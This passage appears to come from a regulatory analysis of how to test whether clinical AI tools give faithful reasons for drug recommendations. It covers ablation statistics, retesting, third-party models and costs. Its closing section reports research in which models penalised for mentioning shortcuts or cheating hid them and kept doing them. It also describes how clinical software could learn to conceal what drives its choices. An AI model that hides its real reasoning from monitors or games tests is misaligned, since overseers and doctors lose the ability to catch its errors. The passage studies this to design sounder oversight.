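Suppose the maker of the diabetes tool picks 200 patients at random and deletes every cited factor from each record. The tool's first choice of drug changes in 172 cases, or 86%. How sure can a regulator be that the true rate is close to 86%?

The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error around a percentage. Its lower end is

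[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.86 and n = 200, this gives (0.8696 − 0.0490) ÷ 1.0192, or about 80.5%. The upper end is about 90%. If the regulator required a lower bound of at least 80%, the tool would only just pass. With 171 cases instead of 172, it would fail.

The same rate is more or less convincing depending on the number of cases:

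| Cases tested | Cases in which the output changed | Rate | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 86% | 74% |
| 200 | 172 | 86% | 80% |
| 800 | 688 | 86% | 83% |

A pass mark of 80% is only an illustration, as there is no accepted figure. Whatever the pass mark, it is a good idea to compare it with the lower end of the interval instead of the observed rate, so that a company can't pass with a handful of lucky cases.

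Even a precise 86% doesn't show that the cited factors mattered more than anything else. If deleting a similar amount of uncited information changed the drug in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%, the tool would be unstable, and deleting the cited factors would have changed the drug only 11 percentage points more often. If deleting the uncited information changed the drug in only 20 cases, or 10%, the gap would be 76 points, which would be much stronger evidence that the cited factors mattered more.

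The score also doesn't show that every cited factor mattered. If the tool lists four factors and only one affects which drug it recommends, deleting all four would still change the drug. A company could exploit this by citing 30 factors for every patient, since almost any recommendation will change when half the record is deleted. The procedure therefore also deletes factors individually, and the results should state how many factors a typical rationale lists.

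The score also doesn't rule out an important factor that the tool never mentions. The recommended drug might depend on both the kidney disease and a colleague's referral letter, so deleting either one would change it. The rationale would pass this test even though it leaves out the letter. Searching for hidden influences helps only with those that testers think of. If they delete the referral letters from 300 records and the drug never changes, the letters could still affect the choice in up to about 1% of cases, and the testers would have learned nothing about the influence of copied notes.

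The 28 cases that didn't change deserve a close look. The 66-year-old woman from the earlier example would be one of them, because her drug depended on a referral letter instead of her kidney disease. If most of the others also had referral letters, the company would have found a specific fault that it could fix or disclose.

The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the reasons are much less faithful. Suppose 30 of the 200 patients have notes translated from another language. If the drug changed for 155 of the other 170 patients (91%) but only 17 of these 30 (57%), the total would still be 172. With so few patients, the interval for the smaller group runs from about 39% to 73%, so the company should test more patients with translated notes before drawing a firm conclusion.

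Finally, the score does not measure the quality of the recommendations, so a tool that always chose the wrong drug would score 100% if its stated reasons were the actual reasons for its choices.

### Retesting after updates

An update can make explanations less faithful without making the output less accurate. Suppose a new version of the diabetes tool picks the right drug 92% of the time, up from 90%, but deleting the cited factors now changes its choice in only 60% of cases, down from 86%. A company that retested only accuracy would call this an improvement. Doctors using the tool would keep checking the displayed reasons, which would now be much less useful for catching its errors.

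The maker should repeat the faithfulness tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions it gives the model, or the way the software finds information in the record. It could do this through a predetermined change control plan, in which it agrees with the FDA before sale what it may change later and how it will test those changes. The plan could set a minimum faithfulness score as well as a minimum accuracy.

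Regular checks are also worthwhile when nobody has announced a change. Each month, the company could rerun a random sample of 200 real cases with the cited factors deleted, and investigate if the output changed in 160 or fewer. If the true rate were still 86%, this threshold would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. It would detect a fall to 75% about 96% of the time, but a fall to 80% only about half the time. Combining several months of results would make smaller declines easier to detect.

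The FDA's idea of having clinicians review samples of real outputs could help find medically unsound reasons, but it can't replace these reruns.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the product on one set of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It also argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells help with monitoring and FDA submissions, so it has a stake in the answer. Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed a similar trade in guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

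Companies have little reason to delay faithfulness testing until after launch, because ablation tests use existing records and put no patient at risk. They have a stronger case for delaying reader studies, which are slow and expensive, but they shouldn't advertise that their explanations help doctors catch errors until they have the results.

### When another company owns the model

Many device makers will build on a language model from another company. Covington says the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product and could not rely only on tests of the underlying model. This makes sense for explanations, because changing a model's instructions may change whether its stated reasons are faithful.

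The device maker can do most of this validation without access to the inside of the model, as Afolabi and colleagues' tests of commercial systems showed. But some providers hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, so the displayed rationale may be the only text the device maker can test.

Unannounced updates are a bigger problem. If the provider replaces the model, the device maker's test results may no longer apply, and the company and its hospitals may not know. The FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls could help. A device maker could insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes, or rerun a standard set of cases every night, as Innolitics has proposed. A small company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer, in which case nightly reruns are its best protection.

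The FDA has also raised the idea of a confidential file that a model developer could submit once and several device makers could refer to. Innolitics says the file could include the model's training data sources, known failures in health care and commitments to give notice of updates. It would be useful to add how often the model's written reasons leave out a planted hint, since every product built on the model could have the same weakness. But the file would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose. Hospitals and device makers could create an incentive by preferring models that have a file.

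### What the tests would cost

Testing key factors should be fairly cheap. Suppose each of the 200 records needs eight versions: the original, one without any of the cited factors, four that each delete one factor, one control and one with a realistic edit. Running each version ten times to allow for random variation takes 16,000 runs. At an assumed five cents a run, that would cost $800.

People's time is the larger expense. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes per edited record checking that it still made sense, 200 records would take about 67 hours of their combined time. A reader study with 1,424 decisions in each of two groups would take at least 237 hours at five minutes a decision.

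*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scalability. The claim-to-test scheme addresses this by requiring the expensive study only from companies that make the most ambitious claim. Regulators could also base the size of each test on the product's place on the FDA's risk grid. They could require 50 cases for a tool that suggests a skin cream, but should require several hundred for one that recommends insulin doses.

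Shared tests would lower costs for small companies and let regulators compare products. Innolitics interprets the FDA's paper as leaving room for them. But a public test may have been in a model's training data, or companies may tune their products to it. Testers can partly solve this problem for faithfulness tests by generating new edits of each record for every round.

### How the tests could backfire

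Penalising software for disclosing bad reasons would be a poor way to enforce faithful explanations, because the software may learn to leave those reasons out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

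Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already produced the effect deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating.

Neither result concerned medicine, but the same thing could easily happen to clinical software. A regulator might object whenever a rationale includes "another doctor has already proposed this drug", because a colleague's opinion isn't clinical evidence. The company could then train the model until that sentence disappears. The screen would show only kidney disease and a guideline, but the referral letter would still influence the choice of drug.

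A regulator should therefore compare a rationale's wording with what happens when testers change the record, and never judge it by the wording alone. It should treat an honest mention of the letter as better than leaving it out. If relying on the letter is a problem, the company should fix the model rather than reword the rationale. The insulin software from He and colleagues shows that companies can be tempted to do the reverse, since the researchers made its explanations more medically correct without changing the model that set the doses.

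Demanding ever higher faithfulness scores could also make the software worse. A good doctor who suspects gout will keep that diagnosis if one of several supporting findings is missing, and good software should too. But if the test removes one cited finding at a time, a company that wants a high score might train its model to change the diagnosis whenever any of them is missing. The explanations would then look more faithful, but the software would be less reliable with the incomplete records that hospitals have. Regulators can reduce this incentive by basing the pass mark on removing all the cited findings together, and by requiring the software to stay accurate when only one is missing.

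A test could make doctors too trusting, because some will read "independently tested explanations" as a promise that the recommendation is right. The company should instead report the result in terms a hospital can use, such as "when we removed the listed factors, the recommendation changed in 172 of 200 cases". A purchasing committee would then know that removing the listed factors made no difference to the recommendation in about one case in seven.
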